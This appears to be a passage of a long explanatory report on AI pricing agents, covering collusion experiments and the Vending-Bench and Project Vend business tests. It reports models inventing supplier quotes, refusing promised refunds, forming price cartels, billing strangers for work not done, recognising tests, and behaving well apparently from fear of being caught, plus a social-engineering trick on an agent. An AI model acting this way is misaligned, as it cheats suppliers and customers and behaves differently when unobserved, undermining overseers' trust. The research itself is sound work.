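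The price wars in the notes were much harsher than the agents' actual responses. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent without the reminder charged only about 1 cent less in the next round, and the same pattern implies a drop of about 2 cents if the rival's price stayed there. If these averages held, undercutting would have been profitable. For example, if both sellers charged $1.80 and one cut its price permanently to $1.70 while the other dropped to $1.78, the first seller's profit would rise from 32.7 to 34.5 cents per potential customer. When the researchers paired an agent that had the reminder with one that didn't, the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more.

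The researchers also told agents that early profit was always better than later profit, which in theory makes high prices harder to sustain. The average price barely changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was $1.79 and the collusion index was about 0.43, so after two years of progress in the models, the sellers still set prices above the competitive level.

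### The same model with different information

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which undercutting is far more tempting. As in the earlier example with ten buyers, the goods are identical and the cheaper seller wins every customer. Each unit costs 10 cents, and buyers will buy 1,000 units a round at any price up to 36 cents. Most of the programs chose from 21 prices, 1.3 cents apart. With steps of that size, undercutting can stop anywhere from 10 to 12.6 cents, which is therefore the competitive range.

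The researchers tested seven standard learning programs, not including Q-learning, in all 28 possible pairings for 10 million rounds each. Prices finished in the competitive range in 25 pairings. The clearest exception was a method called UCB, which treats untested options as promising. Two copies of it kept prices near the ceiling. When both programs used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, they became competitive within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000.

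Bichler and colleagues then gave the language model Gemini 3 Flash the same job in two ways. In the raw-history design, the model received data from up to 100 past rounds, including the rival's prices, and output one price each round. In the summary design, it received a summary of how its own prices had performed, without the rival's prices, once every 25 or 50 rounds. It then assigned a probability to each of the 21 prices, and ordinary software drew each round's price from those probabilities.

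When two raw-history agents competed, buyers kept 15% of the difference between what the goods were worth to them and what the goods cost to supply. That corresponds to an average price of about 32 cents. With two summary agents, buyers kept 95%, and the average price was about 11 cents.

The researchers changed one feature at a time in Calvano and colleagues' market to find out which parts of the design mattered, measuring collusion with an index based on price instead of profit. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left the index near 1, as did shortening the raw history. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw history with a summary each cut the index by roughly half. The full summary design reduced it to 0.13. These effects are approximate because each version had only five runs and the results varied widely.

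The agents' notes fit this pattern. Agents discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes when they had raw histories and could see the rival's prices, for example by warning of price wars, compared with 3–6% when they had summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. An agent that cannot see its rival's prices has less opportunity to reason about how the rival will react. It learns mainly that high prices often fail to sell, and it lowers its price.

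Prices also depended on the rival's method. In one run, a raw-history agent faced a simple rule that raised its price one step after any sale and lowered it one step after a round without sales. From the third round, the agent matched the rule's price. The two split the customers, which counted as a sale under the rule, so both prices rose to the 36-cent ceiling by round 21. The agent had more difficulty raising prices against a better-informed rival, a program that calculated what every price would have earned. The program stayed a step or two below the agent's price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave up its high price and both prices fell to about 19 cents.

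### One agent holds the price, another undercuts it

Bichler and colleagues describe a pattern they call "anchor-and-harvest," in which one agent keeps returning to a high price and another repeatedly undercuts it. In the clearest run, an agent that received the raw history faced one that received summaries but could also see its rival's prices and updated every round. During the last 100 rounds, the first agent always charged 36 cents. The second matched that price in two thirds of the rounds and charged 34.7 cents in the rest.

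When the prices match, each seller earns $130 a round. When the second agent undercuts, it earns $247 and the first earns nothing. Over the 100 rounds, the second agent averages about $169 a round and the first about $87. The split is unfair, but the first agent still earns far more than it would under competition, which would leave each seller with at most $13 a round. The high price can therefore last even though one agent keeps taking advantage of the other. Buyers gain almost nothing from the undercutting, because it lowers the price by only 1.3 cents.

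In another run, the second agent could not see its rival's prices. It learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable and raised its prices after the first agent did. The first agent sometimes undercut the second to win back customers, then returned to a high price. The average price was 26 cents, and the second agent took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Hiding rivals' prices had helped competition when both sellers used the summary design, but it protected buyers much less when one seller kept returning to a high price.

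Adding sellers did not have a consistent effect either. Three-seller markets that mixed these two types of agent ended at about 11 cents. Three raw-history agents charged 26 cents, and a group of four kept the price at the 36-cent ceiling. The researchers ran each combination only once, so it is unclear how often these outcomes would occur.

### Differences in patience, information and number

Real competitors rarely use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested how much this matters in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025), using an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They placed the agents in Calvano and colleagues' market and wrote a discount factor into each agent's instructions. Patient agents had a factor of 0.95, and impatient ones had a factor of zero, so only the current round's profit counted for them.

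| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
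| Both impatient | $1.47 | About 0% |

The impatient agents behaved as theory predicts, unlike GPT-4 in Fish and colleagues' test. The instructions may explain the difference, because giving agents a discount factor of zero is much more explicit than telling them that early profit is better.

Theory also explains why unequal information should help competition. Let D be the profit from undercutting once, C the profit per round from keeping the high price, and N the competitive profit. If the rival detects a price cut with probability ρ and then charges the competitive price forever, high prices hold only if the discount factor is at least

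(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the example with ten buyers, a seller earns $9.90 in a round when it undercuts its rival (D), $5 when both keep the price high (C) and nothing once the rival retaliates (N). Keeping the price high is worthwhile only if the seller values a dollar of profit in the next round at least about 0.495 times as much as a dollar now. If the rival notices a cut only half the time, that minimum rises to about 0.66.

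Pairing models of different sizes barely lowered prices. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, but they took about 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two models of equal size.

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient agents. They compared every result with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and found that five agents charged only 3% above it. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the table uses the benchmarks that the market's demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

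| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 26% |

On this measure, three agents reached the full monopoly price, and five still charged about 15% more than competitive sellers would. The figure for five agents is the average of the lowest prices in the final round, because those agents never settled on a common price. Adding agents did eventually weaken collusion, but by less than the comparison with $1.47 suggests.

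### Who leads prices up and who gains

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models in markets with four sellers. The agents used each company's cheapest version, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index |
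|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

The index for GPT is negative because in most runs its agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides, and not because the agents competed. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where all the sellers stayed at their opening price of $3.00. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents wrote in their notes that the arrangement was stable and cooperative and that no firm had a reason to leave it. These agents received their profit figures every round but did not try the lower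 prices that would have earned them more.

Gemini agents pushed market prices up by starting higher. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00, compared with $2.50 for every Claude agent. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with two Gemini agents and two Claude or DeepSeek agents therefore tended to settle at high prices.

The leader gained less than its followers. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini agents charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents $1.79. This gave DeepSeek a collusion index of 0.87 and Gemini one of 0.59. The gap lasted because, after the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents answered only 22% of new undercuts with a price cut in the next round. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee points out that this creates a problem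 for regulators, because the firm whose agent raises the price may profit little from it, while the firm that gains most may only have followed.

Mixing two models had no consistent effect on collusion. Combining all four models brought half of the runs close to the competitive outcome, and buyers received about 94% of what they would gain if competition replaced monopoly. This was the only effect of mixing that remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The ranking of the models may change with new versions or a different prompt.

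### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three ways of lowering prices in Fish and colleagues' two-seller market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The table gives the results for the prompt that had produced the highest prices. The index is again based on price.

| Change | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 |
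| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | $1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | $1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices around $1.47 | $1.33 | −0.37 |

The second method imitates antitrust damages. Each round, the simulation added up how much a seller had overcharged so far, multiplied the total by a chance of detection that rose with the market price, and deducted the result from the profit the agent saw. The agents saw lower profits from high prices, but Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised a penalty. In the last 50 rounds, the deduction averaged less than 5% of profit. The deduction puts part of the buyers' losses into the seller's feedback, whereas the Q-learning programs had received no information about those losses.

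Adding a competitor had the largest effect, but the result is harder to interpret. Another seller makes a market more competitive even if the agents do not change their behaviour, so Garra used a lower competitive price of $1.38 for comparison. The agents charged less than that, which means they gave up profit. A regulator also cannot easily add a real firm to a market. All these results come from seven runs per condition with one model.

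The evidence on written rules is mixed. The warning cut Garra's index by more than half, and Keppo and colleagues found that agents using GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. But Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

Ordinary prompt wording can lower prices more than the warning or the damages did. In Garra's test, the reminder that lower prices sell more brought the average price down to $1.40 without any other change. But sellers write their own agents' prompts and have little reason to choose wording that lowers everyone's profits.

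### Which designs let competition work

The same problem affects the design that Bichler and colleagues found most competitive. Two agents that saw only summaries of their own results together earned about 5% of the monopoly profit, while two that saw raw price histories earned about 85%. One seller could still gain by switching to summaries while its rival kept its price high. But in the mixed runs, that rival still earned between a fifth and a third of the monopoly profit, far more than the 2–3% each seller earned when both used summaries. These comparisons, which combine slightly different designs and rely partly on single runs, suggest that sellers free to choose would not all adopt the competitive design.

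An online marketplace could make that choice for them. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give pricing agents delayed or summarised data instead of raw rival prices. This would work only if sellers could not collect the prices themselves, as German petrol stations can. Expected damages do not depend on hiding prices, but someone must estimate the competitive price, which is easy in a simulation and difficult in a real market. Using a variety of models may also help, though Lee's results suggest that models from two suppliers are not enough. Separately, Lee and Park (2026) warn in *Market Signal Injection* that forged or manipulated market information can steer pricing agents.

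Having only two sellers is realistic for some local markets, such as German postcodes with two petrol stations. Much else in these simulations is unrealistic. Each seller has one product, never runs out of stock and faces demand that rarely changes, and all sellers set their prices simultaneously. Changes in demand can hide a rival's price cut, although Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added small random changes in demand. The simulations also leave out some ways to collude. Fish and colleagues' agents could not exchange messages, whereas agents in simulated vending businesses have formed cartels by email.

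Firms have begun to use language models for pricing. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Keppo and colleagues judged such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Researchers therefore cannot yet compare prices before and after neighbouring sellers adopt language models, as they did for pricing software at German petrol stations.

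## Simulated vending businesses: Vending-Bench

In Vending-Bench, a language model agent runs a small business for a simulated year, whereas the agents in those pricing experiments could only set prices and had nobody to lie to. The agent finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks a vending machine, answers complaints and sets prices. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, built the test to see whether AI agents could stay coherent over a long task. In 2026 the test also produced some of the most detailed evidence of how agents behave when money is the only measure of success. Several models lied to suppliers, refused refunds and fixed prices with their rivals.

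### Five hundred dollars and one year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the rules of the current version. The agent works for a fictional company and starts with $500. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. These fees total $730 over the year, so an agent that did nothing would run out of cash after 250 days and go bankrupt about 11 days later.

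To earn money, the agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal, then switch to a worse one, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

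The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock doesn't count. The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance and should do "whatever it takes" to increase it.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model tested in the original version had runs that went wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures are more basic than bad conduct. Models have improved a lot since then. By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached an average of $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, as reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

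In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately. TechFeed reported that in the July 2026 games, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

Because they can email, agents in the Arena can make the kind of explicit price-fixing agreement that is illegal for real firms.

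### Refunds, false quotes and a cartel

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, set a record of $8,018 in the single-player test, beating the previous best of $5,478 by Gemini 3 Pro. According to Inc., Andon Labs wrote that the new model "took concerning actions more often than prior models".

The agent also cheated customers. When one bought an expired Snickers bar, the agent agreed to a refund but then decided not to pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. At the end of the year, the agent listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars.

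The agent also made false claims to suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, although it had been buying from competitors too. It got a 40% discount. It also claimed that others had offered it chips for 50 to 80 cents, when no one had.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the agent congratulated itself, according to the news story *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026): "My pricing coordination worked". When a rival's machine ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%. This increase was a response to scarcity, as with Hayek's tin, and required no deception, so it differs from the offences that press reports listed it with.

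Opus 4.7 used the same tactics and earned more on its own, with an average of $10,937, but it made less money than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when the two competed in the Arena. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 also quoted real prices when it bargained with suppliers, though it took part in price cartels.

This shows that an agent can win without cheating, but it does not show that honesty helped. In the single-player test, GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524, about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7.

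### Better conduct and a lower score

Results for the next Claude model, Opus 4.8, seemed to show that behaving well reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the model joined fewer cartels than earlier models and that testers found no deception. Its score also fell, and was too low for the top ten on a later leaderboard, where tenth place was $7,343.

Fewer cartels cannot explain the drop in Opus 4.8's single-player score, because an agent without rivals has nobody to collude with. Honesty towards suppliers might explain part of it, but the model also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, one of Andon Labs' robotics tests, which does not involve bargaining. A post on Backlist, a daily selection of social media posts, gives another possible explanation, which is the model's weak resistance to adversarial agents. Anthropic had identified this weakness in its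 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. An agent that is easy to cheat will earn less in a simulation full of dishonest suppliers, whether or not it is honest itself.

It is also unclear why the model behaved better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the model as "scared of getting caught". An agent that behaves well for that reason may stop once it is confident nobody is checking.

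In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to the earlier tactics. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion.

In other business simulations run by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two models with the same tendency to collude would differ by at least this much about one time in ten, so the gap could be due to chance.

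### The price floor at $2.15

In July 2026, the newer models Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the Arena. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes one of their pricing agreements. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

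To see what the penny could be worth, suppose 90 people a day want a bottle, each machine holds 60, and buyers go to the cheapest machine that still has any. Every agent refills its machine overnight.

| Prices | GPT-5.6 Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol charges $2.14, rivals $2.15 | $38.40 | $9.75 |
| All charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |
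| All charge $1.60 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost doubles its profit by breaking its promise, because it sells 60 bottles a day instead of 30. But if it could refill its machine only every second day, it would sell 60 bottles in two days at either price and would earn 60 cents less by breaking the promise.

Buyers gain very little when GPT-5.6 Sol breaks the price agreement. In the example, its price of $2.14 saves them a total of 60 cents a day, or 90 cents if the rivals match it. A price war that cut the price to $1.60 would save them $49.50 a day. Competition can therefore break a cartel without bringing prices close to cost, and afterwards each seller still has a strong reason to agree to a new price floor.

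Retaliation could have deterred the cheating. One day of undercutting earns GPT-5.6 Sol an extra $18.90, but each day of a price war at $1.60 costs it $16.50 compared with the agreed price. A two-day price war would therefore cost it $33, more than it gained by undercutting.

Opus 5 nevertheless broke 11 truces across all its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 played six games, so it broke nearly two truces per game. Its rivals must have accepted new truces after earlier ones had failed, or had several in force at once.

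Standard game theory predicts that such truces will not form when everyone knows the end date. Nobody can punish a price cut on the last day, so every seller should undercut then. Sellers can foresee this, so they have no reason to keep prices high the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first. The agents evidently did not reason this way, or did not expect their rivals to. People in experiments also often cooperate in games with a fixed end.

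### Two different scores for Opus 5

TechFeed gives Arena balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Some press reports gave the wrong result for these games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 finished the contest with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that was its average in the single-player test.

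The wrong figure makes the agent that broke the most truces appear to have won easily, when it came second.

Arena balances are usually lower than single-player ones, as the next table shows. It includes three models that Andon Labs tested in September and wrote about in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena | Difference | Cartels in those Arena games |
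|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% | Yes |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% | No |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% | No |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% | No |

Sharing customers at one location could lower the machines' balances even if rivalry did not bring prices down. But the agents in the July cartels kept no more of their single-player earnings than the September agents, which did not collude. They should have kept more if the cartels had worked well. The comparison is rough because the models and their opponents differed, but together with the record of broken truces, it suggests that the cartels were too unstable to protect their members' profits.

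### Newer models that refuse cartels and still lie

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times in September and rejected it every time. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If six of the ten games would have had a cartel regardless of which model played, the probability that all six would be Opus 5's is 1 in 210.

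Opus 5.5 also faced different opponents, neither of which colluded. That may have made it easier to refuse to fix prices, but it cannot fully explain why the model repeatedly considered doing so and decided against it. The model also still had an incentive to fix prices. Its refusals most likely came from a change in how Anthropic trained it, which is a restraint from outside the market.

Despite that restraint, all three of the September models lied to suppliers, even by Andon Labs' narrow definition. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes honest mistakes, which are common because models often misremember prices.

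On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts "for months". It had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and asked the supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, which would save $350 on a thousand cans.

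Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that was charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45, and soon told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. It also wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It kept goods that it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Invented quotes undermine the price signals that markets depend on. A supplier can learn about the market from hearing that a competitor really sells soda for $1.00, but if the claim is false, the supplier may give up its profit, or even sell at a loss, to match an offer that never existed. In the simulation, the lie improves the agent's balance at the supplier's expense.

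Customers bore the cost of refused refunds. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid them only $8.54 across its six Arena games, or about $1.42 per simulated year. Andon Labs says that sales depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, but its list does not mention how the machine treated earlier customers. If past treatment has no effect on sales, the agent saves money with every refund it refuses and will not learn to pay refunds from its profits and losses. Customers of a real machine could stop using it, complain to its owner or dispute the card payment. But many would not bother over a $2 snack, so this restraint might be fairly weak for real machines too.

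### Whether misconduct pays

The single-player averages do not reveal a simple link between bad conduct and money.

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct in either version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels and paid almost no refunds |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes and paid no refunds |
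| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes, organised a cartel and avoided refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and paid refunds, but joined cartels |

The two models that told suppliers the truth earned the most and the least. Andon Labs finds that the best performers work steadily all year and buy at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Lying can get a good price, as the $1.00 soda shows, but GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the models that lied, and it did so without lying.

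Small differences between these averages mean little because each average comes from only five or six runs. The averages for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart, but the leaderboard gives margins of ±$2,094 and ±$1,181. A bigger problem is that the models differ in skill as well as honesty, so comparing them cannot isolate how lying affects the balance. A better experiment would run the same model many times with and without a rule against false statements and compare the balances.

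Until someone does that, we can conclude only that a high score does not require cheating and that nothing in the test reliably makes cheating unprofitable. GPT-6 Astra earned its $15,515 honestly, but a principal who looked only at the final balance could not know that.

### An instruction to win, with nobody to enforce the rules

Telling an agent to do "whatever it takes" somewhat encourages it to behave ruthlessly. The fixed end date does too, because a good reputation is worth nothing after the final day. A real owner would normally want the business to continue, and would be liable if it broke the law.

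The instruction's wording may explain why so many models misbehaved, but not why some did so much more than others. Given the same goal, GPT-5.5 paid every refund, GPT-6 Astra never lied and Opus 5.5 rejected cartels. General measures of honesty do not explain the differences either. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, only days before reports of its conduct in the Arena.

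TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, and later proposed price floors and ways of dividing up products anyway. In a real market, a prosecutor who read its emails would find this kind of collusion much easier to prove than coordination between pricing programs that don't exchange messages. In the simulation, no court or regulator could punish an agent, and its score fell only if the misconduct lost money.

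### Agents that suspect a test

The models may also act differently because they realise the business is not real. An agent could reasonably think that lying to a simulated supplier harms nobody, and the test would then exaggerate how badly it would treat real people. It could also behave better than usual because it thinks researchers are watching.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how strongly such suspicions can affect an agent. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, summarised Andon Labs' account of its runs in November. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it, including that each product had a set sensitivity to price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took customer complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands.

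The model placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It came twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributed the poor result only partly to the model's reluctance to take risks. The model also bargained weakly and had trouble keeping track of its own past actions.

Agents have misbehaved in tests with real money as well as in simulations. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately, and none of the seven agents earned any revenue.

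High simulated profits have not carried over to real businesses so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models started 15 real companies under rules that banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every company had lost money by the end of that period. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per company and no sales.

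## A real shop run by an AI: Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to set up a shop run by an AI agent in its San Francisco office, and named the experiment Project Vend. The agent lost money, as the 15 companies later did, even though it had a month and an office full of willing buyers, while they had only 77 hours to find customers. Unlike later models in the simulated vending businesses, it did not fix prices or cheat suppliers. Its main weakness was that it gave customers almost anything they asked for.

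### A small fridge and a bankruptcy warning

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

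Claudius had a profit goal and a budget constraint. Its instructions were to "generate profits" and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

Claudius still passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

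The largest losses came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee jokingly asked for a cube, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. Strong demand was misleading feedback because each additional order increased the loss. If a cube costs $80 and sells for $60, ten orders lose $200.

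Claudius also gave discount codes to people who asked, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. On a drink that costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents.

### Why the losses did not correct it

Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* reports that the shop's balance fell from $1,000 to under $800 in the month. At that rate the money would have lasted about five months, so the budget never prevented the agent from doing anything.

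Profit and loss feedback could have worked sooner, but Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. It depended on notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. When an employee questioned the 25% discount, Claudius agreed, and after more discussion it announced that it would abolish discount codes. Although it had reached the right conclusion, it was offering them again within days.

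Customers had little reason to help the shop make money, since they gained from every bad deal they could talk Claudius into and the experiment's hosts covered the losses. A human shopkeeper would be losing their own money and would probably become suspicious. Anthropic speculated that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

The same problem appeared elsewhere. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines were run by agents using six language models and had more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened.

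One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 with that credit, so he paid nothing and had $49,000 left to spend. The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, it had accepted orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill, for $40 in revenue.

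The agent had about $1,000 at the time, but its balance did not limit what it could promise. People prevented the loss. After customers asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. In another case, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human had to approve every purchase.

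Reminders about profit helped for a while. Andon Labs found that the reminders could counteract the steady flow of requests for special treatment from its own staff and from well-meaning customers.

### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by December 2025 across the shop's four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Claudius could now reliably find goods and price them above cost when customers dealt with it in good faith, but it still could not always make a profit on its most popular items.

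Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed many things at once:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | No separate result |
| Required checks of cost and delivery time before any quote | Higher, more realistic prices and longer waits; one of the most effective changes |
| Inventory system that shows what each item cost | No separate result |
| Payment links that let Claudius collect money before ordering | No separate result |
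| An AI chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but more refunds and store credit |
| A second agent for custom merchandise | Many profitable products, including some tungsten cubes |

Two of these changes resemble the no-loss rule that Gode and Sunder gave their random bidders. A seller that can see what it paid for an item and has to check that figure before quoting a price can avoid selling at a loss without being a good negotiator.

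The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, was supposed to pressure Claudius to perform. It set sales targets and ruled out margins below 50%. But it approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently, turning down more than a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credit doubled.

The refunds may have been worse than the discounts. Suppose an item costs $5 and sells for $10. A 20% discount still leaves a profit of $3, but a full refund to a customer who keeps the item loses $5. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suggested that the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive.

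### Procedures or better models

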